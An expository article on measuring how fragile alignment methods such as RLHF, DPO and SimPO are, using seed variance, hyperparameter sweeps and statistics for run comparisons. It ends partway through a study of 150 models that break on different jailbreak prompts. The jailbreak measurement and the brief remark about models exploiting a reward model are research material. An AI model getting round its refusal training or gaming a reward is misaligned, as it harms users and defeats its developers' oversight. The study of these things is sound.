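# Seed Variance and Hyperparameter Sweeps as Measures of How Fragile an Alignment Method Is

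## The question and the training methods it concerns

An alignment method is a training procedure that developers use to make an AI model behave as they intend. For language models, the two best known are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Each takes a model that already writes fluently and shifts it towards answers that people prefer. Before training starts, developers must choose values for the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes. A setting is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines these random choices. A run is one complete training with one seed and one setting.

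Researchers who propose a new method commonly report its score at its best setting, which can hide weaker results at other settings. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained one Microsoft language model, Phi-3 Medium, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and LN-DPO. They ran a sweep for each method, which means they tried many settings over a stated range, and used a separate model to score the answers. At their best settings, the three methods' average scores were within about 0.05 points of each other, with DPO at 1.6. DPO's answer beat SimPO's on 47.5% of test prompts when both methods were at their best setting, but on 44.3% when both were at their 75th-percentile setting. Ahrabian and colleagues call DPO's decline sharp, which seems strong for three percentage points, but they also report that many DPO runs never improved on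 the starting model. The choice among these methods should matter much more to a developer who can do only three runs than to one who can do a hundred.

### Why measure simplicity at all

Many researchers expect simpler training methods to be more stable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describing RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure" and their own method as stable, computationally light and able to work without significant tuning. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, presented their method as simpler still because it doesn't need the second model that DPO keeps in memory for comparison.

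The expectation also has recent support from outside alignment. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to solve mathematics problems with a deliberately simple form of reinforcement learning, using the same fixed hyperparameters for both. Accuracy rose smoothly over thousands of steps, and the first model averaged 54.9% across nine benchmarks, against 53.1% for a rival with a nine-stage training pipeline. He and colleagues read the lack of retuning as a sign of "genuine robustness", but one long run for each of two models is thin evidence for that claim. They also took their hyperparameters from common practice, so other people had already done much of the tuning. When they added two standard refinements, a penalty on long answers and a more forgiving answer checker, performance could get worse, which suggests that the method is robust to some changes but not others.

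*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, makes a safety argument for simplicity. In its example, a programmer could hide a file of passwords behind more and more locks, or could store only a one-way scramble of each password, so that a thief who reads the file learns little. The scramble is better because the case for the system's safety no longer depends on nobody reading the file. The dialogue concludes that such a case should rest on as few assumptions as possible, but cautions that two true assumptions are better than one false one. By analogy, a hyperparameter that works only within a narrow band adds an assumption, because the developer has to trust that the value that suited this model and this data will suit the next ones.

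If the expectation is right, a developer choosing between two methods with equal best scores should take the simpler one, and would want to know which that is before release, while it is still easy to change course. The inventor's written description isn't enough to tell, because it can leave out things the method needs in order to work. One proposal is to measure this hidden complexity by training repeatedly with different seeds, sweeping the settings, and using the spread of the results as a score.

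### RLHF: a reward and a penalty

Both methods usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and trains it further on examples of good answers. Later training starts from the resulting model. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how far later training moves the model from this starting point.

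Next the developer collects preference pairs. The SFT model produces two answers to a prompt $x$, and a person (or another model) picks the better one. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. In RLHF these pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

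$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The language model then trains to score well, under a penalty for wandering off. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective is

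$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

or, in words, the expected reward minus the KL coefficient $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

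Researchers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the model in training, calculating how many times likelier each answer is under that model than under the reference model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the sampled answers are typically twenty times likelier under the model in training, the divergence is about 3.

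Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a language model that moves far from them can earn high scores that don't reflect the quality of its answers. Second, without the penalty, the language model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. The JustRL recipe has no KL penalty, but its reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, not from a learned reward model.

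Developers cannot optimise this objective by ordinary gradient methods alone, because choosing words is a discrete step. The standard tool is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers and makes those that score better than expected more likely. PPO clips its objective to discourage large updates. Developers train a second network, the critic, alongside the language model to estimate the expected reward.

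### DPO: the same aim in one loss

DPO comes from a piece of algebra on the RLHF objective. For any given reward, the objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, more steeply when $\lambda$ is small. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives

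$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. The resulting formula for the probability of a human preference contains only the language model and the reference model. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

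The quantity that survives the cancellation is the margin. It is how much more strongly the model in training favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \;-\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the notation of Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, the loss for one pair is then

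$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

Here $\beta$ (beta) is DPO's own coefficient. Researchers usually interpret it as serving the role of the KL coefficient, though Kruzhilov shows that it also rescales the updates. At the start of training, the new model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the value of beta. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 3 units higher than the preferred answer's, and after some training the new model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 2 units higher than the rejected answer's. The margin is then 5, and with beta at 0.1 the loss has fallen to about 0.47.

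SimPO and LN-DPO are small edits to this loss. LN-DPO divides each answer's log-probability terms by the answer's length, so that long answers do not dominate. SimPO also divides by length, drops the reference model altogether, and subtracts a fixed target, gamma, that the preferred answer has to clear:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

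### Complexity on the page and off it

Some of a method's complexity is visible in its number of hyperparameters. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) reports this number for reinforcement learning algorithms published between 1983 and 2023. Q-learning, from 1989, has 3 hyperparameters. DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, has 16, and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, has 25. PPO has 24, and DreamerV3, a 2023 system that learns a model of its environment, has 41. These counts exclude choices about the shape of the network.

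Even counting hyperparameters is not straightforward. For PPO, Adkins and colleagues took the table in the original paper and added hyperparameters from a later blog post about implementation. Some of PPO's 24 hyperparameters were therefore hidden complexity until someone went through the code and wrote them down.

DPO looks very simple by comparison. It adds one hyperparameter, beta, to the learning rate and the others that any fine-tuning needs, as does LN-DPO. SimPO adds two, beta and gamma, so by this count it is more complex than DPO, even though it discards the reference model and Meng and colleagues call it simpler. The sweep by Ahrabian and colleagues, however, suggests that DPO is more sensitive to its settings. DPO scored better at lower values of beta, but its scores also varied more there, whereas SimPO's results varied relatively little with either of its hyperparameters.

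Counting hyperparameters gives each one the same weight, whether it works anywhere between 0.01 and 10 or fails outside a band a few percent wide. Adkins and colleagues point out a related limitation of their own sensitivity score, which measures how much results depend on the choice of setting. Two algorithms can get the same score even if one has a single sensitive hyperparameter and the other has dozens that interact.

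Good hyperparameter values can also differ between projects. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO across all their experiments. Ahrabian and colleagues, using a different model and different data, recommend 1.0 to 1.5 and suspect that the length of the training answers explains the difference. SimPO may well work across a range of settings within one project and still need retuning for the next.

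In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied only the learning rate and beta while training Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings ended up about 295 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the better model should win about 84.5% of comparisons. The whole benefit of DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO. Changing the preference data also changed the ranking of the settings. For the two largest models, the best setting on the first dataset was the worst of the nine tried on the second. These results are hard to reconcile with the original promise that DPO needs little tuning, and no one could have predicted them from the loss.

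### Three meanings of fragility, and two claims

People use the word "fragile" for at least three different things here, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

*Spread across seeds* is how much results differ between runs with the same setting but different seeds. A developer who does everything the same way can still get a different model by luck.

*Dependence on settings* is how much results change when the developer chooses different hyperparameters. The 295-point gap between the best and worst settings is an example, but Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each setting with a single seed, so some unknown part of the gap could be luck. Separating the effect of the settings from luck requires several seeds at every setting. Kruzhilov did this on a small scale, training one 4-billion-parameter model with five seeds at each of four values of beta.

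*Fragility of the finished model* concerns how the model behaves after training, when it receives unfamiliar inputs or somebody trains it further. A method could produce nearly the same model from every seed and at every sensible setting, and all of those models could fail on the same unusual request. Such failures need not occur by chance. MIRI's dialogue describes a hypothetical program with so many possible inputs that random ones would never hit a bad case before the end of the universe, though an intelligent adversary who understands the program may find one. Varying the seed is more like trying random inputs than like searching for a bad case as an adversary would.

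The proposal is to score methods by how much their results vary across random seeds and hyperparameter settings, and to use that spread to draw conclusions about hidden complexity and about the finished model. Either conclusion could be true without the other.

One claim is that the spread in a method's results measures its complexity, because methods that need more undocumented care should scatter more. This claim is circular unless complexity is defined without reference to the spread. For example, DPO has fewer hyperparameters of its own than SimPO. If DPO's results still scattered more, a defender of the claim could reply that DPO must have more hidden complexity, but only by defining complexity as whatever makes results scatter.

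The other claim is that the spread predicts later failure, meaning that methods with widely scattered results tend to produce models that misbehave after release. This could be true even if the spread had nothing to do with complexity, since careless preference labels, for example, could cause both the scatter and the misbehaviour. A simple method can also teach a model the wrong thing every time, so the claim could be false even if the spread measured complexity perfectly.

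## How many seeds are needed, and how to report the uncertainty

A fragility score based on the spread between runs is only as good as the estimate of that spread, which depends on how many seeds the researcher tries. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, ran into this problem well before anyone suggested scoring alignment methods this way. They mostly train agents on video games and simulated robots, where repeating a run is feasible, and their statistical methods would be used to calculate a fragility score.

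### Identical methods that look different

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. Averaged over the whole of training, the test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large when no real difference exists, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The difference could have been published as an improvement if the two groups had been labeled as different algorithms.

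There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and for almost any ten runs, some of those divisions will make the two groups look different. The experiment therefore shows that the mistake can happen, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) estimated the rate. It took 42 runs of DDPG, another standard algorithm, on the same robot, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested each pair of groups for a difference. A test at the 0.05 level should give a false positive 5% of the time. With five runs per group, one common test (the bootstrap, explained below) gave one about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, had a lower rate, but it was still above 5%.

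These error rates matter because five runs was more than usual at the time. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that averaged fewer than five, and others that reported only their best few runs.

They also compared three public implementations of TRPO, using the same network and hyperparameters and five runs each. The average scores on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors (the uncertainty in each average) of 140, 317 and 256. Code details missing from the published description probably made more difference here than luck did. A seed study would miss this hidden complexity because it uses only one implementation.

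The spread also depended on the task, so it makes little sense to quote DDPG's seed variance without naming the task. For DDPG on HalfCheetah, the 95% interval for the average score ran from 3,664 to 6,574. On Hopper, a less stable one-legged robot, it ran from 607 to 2,370, with the upper end nearly four times the lower. TRPO's interval on Hopper was only 2,854 to 3,076.

### A hundred runs of each algorithm

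Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, asked how many runs are enough. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives each agent only two to three hours of play to learn. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew small subsets of those runs to imitate studies other researchers might have done.

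Researchers usually summarized results on this benchmark by averaging the runs on each game, rescaling the averages so that random play scores 0 and a typical human scores 1, and taking the median across the 26 games. This median varied widely from one subset to the next. Agarwal and colleagues found that settling a comparison took closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 commonly thought sufficient. In one test, they compared an algorithm, SPR, with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

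More runs don't make scores comparable if researchers measure them differently. The published results for CURL, another of the five algorithms, were the maximum over evaluations during training, whereas the normal practice is to report performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older algorithm, the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

### The bootstrap, step by step

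Their main recommendation was to replace single numbers with interval estimates. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, would produce an interval containing the true value about 95% of the time. The bootstrap makes such an interval by treating the existing runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. For $N$ runs on each of $M$ games, the stratified version goes as follows:

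1. For each game separately, draw $N$ scores at random from that game's runs, replacing each score after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary of interest, such as the median across games, from the new set of scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the resulting summaries, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

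The procedure is called "stratified" because its first step never mixes scores from different games. To check it, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times and drew 10,000 small sets of runs from those. The intervals contained the 200-run value about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three.

Suppose, for example, that one method scores 60, 70 and 80 in three runs of the same test. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores with replacement, and one of them, or 3.7%, is three 60s. That is more than the 2.5% that the procedure cuts off at each end, so the interval must begin at 60. By the same reasoning it ends at 80, which makes the "95% interval" the range of the three runs. The true median lies outside that range whenever all three runs land on the same side of it. This happens one time in four, so the interval contains the true median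 only 75% of the time.

For bell-shaped data, the t-distribution gives a more accurate interval. This interval is the average plus or minus $t \cdot s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average). The multiplier $t$ is larger when there are fewer runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample. The interval in the example becomes 45 to 95.

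Pooling 26 games smooths out this coarseness, but it doesn't stop the bootstrap from underestimating variance. Three resampled runs have, on average, a third less variance than three new runs would. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, this makes the interval for an average score about 18% too narrow, however many games are pooled. Pooling also explains why the published advice seems to conflict. Colas and colleagues, who worked with one task at a time, advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, while Agarwal and colleagues are satisfied with ten runs on each of 26 games.

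Alignment researchers can't copy the 26-game version directly. In Atari, each game has its own training runs, so luck on one game is independent of luck on the next. A language model is trained once and then tested on everything, so a bad run can lower all its scores together. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares two ways of training language-model agents, accounts for this by resampling seeds first and then test items. It has only three seeds, and it acknowledges that this makes the interval's coverage approximate. All three of its intervals exclude zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. When all three seeds favour the same method, every resample of them must favour it too, and three seeds will agree by luck one time in four. The paper's stronger evidence is that the new method won all nine comparisons, across three seeds and three environments. If the comparisons were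 independent, one method or the other would win all nine by luck only one time in 256.

### Rare failures, and summaries that hide them

Agarwal and colleagues also proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games there are 260 scores, so it drops 65 from each end and averages the middle 130. Unlike the median, it is affected by how badly an algorithm does on nearly half the games, and it gives much narrower intervals for the same number of runs.

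They recommend a performance profile alongside it. For every possible threshold $\tau$, the profile shows what share of the runs scored above it:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[x_{m,n} > \tau\right]$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on game $m$, and the bracket is 1 if the run clears the threshold and 0 otherwise. A higher curve is better. The curve crosses one half at the median score, and a single outlier among 260 runs can move the curve by at most 1/260 at any point.

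Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, object that trimming can discard important runs. They trained DQN on several small tasks and found rare, catastrophic failures on nearly every one. In Cliff World, some agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time, and others stayed in a corner forever. An interquartile mean drops such runs as outliers. Patterson and colleagues accept it for its original purpose of stopping a few trivial or impossible games from dominating an average over many games, but they think using it for a single method on a single task ignores the algorithm's shortcomings.

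The interquartile mean is unsuitable as a fragility score because it can hide failures. If a method fails in 5 of 20 runs, the interquartile mean drops all five, and the method scores almost the same as one that never fails. A performance profile includes the failed runs, which appear at its left-hand end. For DPO, a developer could use the profile to find the share of runs that beat the starting model. That share is more useful than the average when many runs never improve on the starting model, as in Ahrabian and colleagues' sweep.

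Interval estimates from a small number of runs can also miss the effect of rare failures. On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of DQN runs score very badly. Patterson and colleagues computed several kinds of interval from ten runs, and four of the intervals missed the true average, which they had estimated from 250 runs. The ten runs happened to include no bad ones, which has a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The sample Bernstein interval, which assumes much less about the data, did contain the true average. But it was so wide that telling DQN apart from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

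The choice of measurement can hide failures too. In Mountain Car, an agent has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, and some versions of the task end each attempt after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues found that this limit made an algorithm look better and more consistent than a 10,000-step limit did, because it capped how badly a run could score. Win rates and ratings on a fixed scale are also capped, so a run that badly damages a language model may score little worse than one that fails to improve it.

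### Comparing two averages

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly uncertainty falls as seeds are added. CRAX is a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a reward but must keep a separate cost, such as collisions, below a limit. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. More seeds narrowed the interval only slightly further.

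Most of the early fall in the interval's width probably comes from the t multiplier, which drops from 12.7 at two seeds to 2.8 at five. Averaging alone would only have narrowed the interval from 90% to 57%. On two of the tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% of the mean with all 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results.

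A power calculation turns the question round, and asks how many seeds it takes to detect a difference of a given size. Let $\sigma$ be the true standard deviation between seeds and $d$ the true difference between two methods' averages. With $n$ seeds for each method, the measured difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. It has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $d$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

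$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to language models, with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. (The rounded constants give exactly 98 for the last figure, but more decimal places give just over 98, which rounds up.) Because $d$ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed. The fall in DPO's win rate against SimPO that Ahrabian and colleagues called sharp was about 3 points. If their runs had the same standard deviation, confirming a gap of that size would take around 44 seeds per method.

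The $\sigma$ in the formula must measure how much a new seed would change the result. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty that comes from a small test set, because neither measures this. Test-set noise is a particular problem for a fragility score because it adds to the spread between seeds. If every seed produces an equally good model that wins half its comparisons, and the developer scores each run on a different set of 500 prompts, the results will still have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Using the same prompts for every run removes some of this noise, and using more prompts reduces it further.

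Researchers usually estimate the standard deviation $\sigma$ from a small pilot study, which often leads them to plan too few runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, each method needs 17 runs. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the formula then gives only 7. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the formula gives.

Comparing several methods further raises the number of seeds needed. Five methods make ten pairs, and if none of the methods differ, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten pairs, this raises the number of seeds needed to detect a 3-point gain from 44 to 74.

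Pairing runs reduces the number of seeds needed to compare two methods. If the methods share sources of randomness, such as the order of the training examples, a researcher can take the difference within each pair of runs, which cancels the variation they have in common. When the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many seeds. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving each source of randomness its own seed, because with a single global seed, the methods stop receiving the same random numbers as soon as one of them draws an extra number.

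### Estimating the spread itself

All of this concerns averages, but a fragility score ranks methods by their spread, which a few runs estimate much less precisely. With five runs of bell-shaped data, the sample standard deviation typically differs from the true value by about 35%. The same five runs can estimate the average quite well. If a method wins 60% of comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the standard error of that average is 2.2 points, or less than 4% of the average.

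The exact interval comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes how the sample variance $s^2$ scatters around the true variance $\sigma^2$ when the data are normal, meaning bell-shaped. The quantity $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

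With five seeds, the two chi-square values are 11.14 and 0.484, and the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the sample value. A developer who measures a standard deviation of 3 points can conclude only that the true value is probably between 1.8 and 8.6 points.

To compare two methods, one divides the larger sample variance by the smaller. With five seeds each, this ratio has to exceed 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so one standard deviation must be more than about 3.1 times the other. The table gives both thresholds for other numbers of seeds.

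| Seeds per method | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Ratio of standard deviations needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | mean ± 2.48 s | 0.52 s to 6.29 s | 6.2 |
| 5 | mean ± 1.24 s | 0.60 s to 2.87 s | 3.1 |
| 10 | mean ± 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.83 s | 2.0 |
| 20 | mean ± 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.46 s | 1.6 |
| 50 | mean ± 0.28 s | 0.84 s to 1.25 s | 1.3 |

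The last column gives only the threshold that the measured ratio has to exceed. For an 80% chance of exceeding it, a study needs about 18 seeds per method if one method's true standard deviation is twice the other's, and about 49 if it is 1.5 times the other's. Five seeds can show that one method is far less stable than another, but they are too few to rank methods with broadly similar stability.

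Colas and colleagues' data contain a good example, although they use it to make a different point. They compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. With five seeds each, the standard deviations were 1,341 for action noise and 990 for weight noise. With ten seeds each, they were 1,086 and 1,454. Judged by seed variance, action noise would be the more fragile version in the first experiment and the less fragile one in the second. Neither ratio comes close to the threshold in the table. The averages were much more consistent, with weight noise ahead by 1,382 points in the first experiment and 1,633 in the second.

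Verma reports a larger gap in spread between seeds. Storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third of its value in the usual 16-bit format. If the effect is real, it is some evidence against the idea that spread reflects the complexity of a method, because the two arms differed in number format. With five seeds per arm, a ratio of 3 falls just short of significance, so the result would need more seeds than that to be significant.

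### When the runs are not bell-shaped

The intervals in the table assume normally distributed data, and training results often aren't normal. Suppose that 95% of a method's runs score about 60, with a standard deviation of 2, and the other 5% collapse to about 20. The true standard deviation over all runs is 8.9. A study with five seeds has a 77% chance of including no collapsed runs, in which case it will report a standard deviation of about 2. Otherwise it will usually include one and report about 18, so it will almost never report a value near 8.9. Even with 20 seeds, more than a third of studies would include no collapsed runs.

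Suppose that two researchers each run five seeds of this same method under different names. About 35% of the time, one of them sees a collapse and the other doesn't. Their standard deviations then differ by a factor of about nine, well past the 3.1 threshold, so one method is wrongly classed as significantly more fragile than the other. Henderson and colleagues showed that identical methods can appear to have different averages. When failures are occasional, the same error is far more common for spreads, and a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them more than a third of the time.

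Results with two peaks cause similar trouble when one peak is much smaller. In 1,000 runs of DQN on Mountain Car at one setting, Patterson and colleagues found that most agents scored about −450 and some about −250, for an average of −425. If the peaks are narrow, roughly one run in eight belongs to the smaller one, and about half of all five-seed studies would miss it. Two peaks of equal size are easier to detect, but the standard deviation describes them poorly, because a method that either works or fails can have the same standard deviation as one whose results vary smoothly.

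Patterson and colleagues suggest describing this kind of variation with tolerance intervals. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval converges to the range that contains a chosen share of runs, such as 90%, whereas a confidence interval for the average shrinks towards zero width. A tolerance interval can be calculated without assuming a particular distribution, but this requires a large sample. Even if the interval stretches from the worst observed run to the best, it takes 46 runs to be 95% confident that it contains 90% of all possible runs. With five runs, one can be 95% confident only that it contains 34% of them.

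A simpler option is to define failure in advance and report how often it happens. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this for agents trained with 50 seeds. When all 50 succeed, its 95% interval for the success rate runs from 92.9% to 100%, so the true failure rate could still be about 7%. By the same formula, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 43%. For a developer who plans to train once and release the result, the failure rate estimates the chance that the run will fail.

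All these numbers are for one setting. Mahadik and colleagues used a grid of nine settings for DPO. Running 20 seeds at each setting would raise the total from 9 runs to 180 for each model and dataset.

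## How much alignment results vary between seeds

A language model is trained in several stages, each with its own randomness, so a developer who wants to train one 20 times with different seeds has to decide which stage's seed to change. An agent that learns a video game from scratch goes through only one stage, so a single seed can cover all the randomness in its training. Safety researchers have mostly repeated only the later, cheaper stages of language model training.

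### What a seed controls

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining seed usually fixes both the random initial weights and the random order of the training text. Alignment happens in post-training, which covers supervised fine-tuning and then DPO or RLHF. Post-training starts from the weights of the pretrained model, called the base model, so its seed may fix only the order of the examples. In RLHF, the seed also affects the answers that the model samples during training.

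Many developers save memory by freezing the model and training an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's layers. One matrix starts at random values determined by the seed, and the other starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect on the model's answers until training begins.

The finished model's answers also vary at random, because language models usually draw each word from a list of probabilities. A number called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at temperature 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. A sampling seed fixes these random draws. Changing the seed can change the answers a researcher sees, but it doesn't change the model.

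Two training runs with the same seed can still give different results, because the seed doesn't control the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Graphics processors split large sums into pieces that may finish in a different order each time. Each tiny difference feeds into the next update, so the two runs can drift apart.

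If these sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{base}} + \sigma^2_{\text{post}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{measurement}}}{m}$$

The base-model variance comes from pretraining, and the post-training variance comes from the alignment stage. The measurement variance comes from scoring a limited number, $m$, of sampled answers. Hardware contributes to all three, so it has no separate term.

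Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percentage points between base models and 2 points between post-training runs. A developer scores 500 answers from each model, and about 30% of them are failures. A single answer, counted as 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of about 46 points, so the measurement variance is 46²/500, or about 4.2. The total variance is 9 + 4 + 4.2, which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Scoring 5,000 answers would reduce it to 3.7, and scoring more could not reduce it below 3.6. A developer with only one base model would not observe the variation between base models, so with 5,000 answers per model they would measure a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

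### A grid of 150 models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the variation from the base model and from post-training separately. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They started with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection, each with 1 billion parameters. These covered 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds for each. A recipe is a body of pretraining text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. They gave each base model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate classifier judged which answers were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals.

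They then calculated how closely the failure rates of two models matched, prompt by prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of failure rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Even two identical models would fall short of 1, because 20 random answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the measured correlation $r$ by the reliability of the two measurements:

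$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

The reliability $\rho$ of a model's failure rates is the correlation they would have with failure rates from a second, independent set of 20 answers per prompt. The estimate of $\rho$ compares the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones. If two models each have a reliability of 0.95 and the measured correlation between their failure rates is 0.95, the corrected correlation is 1.

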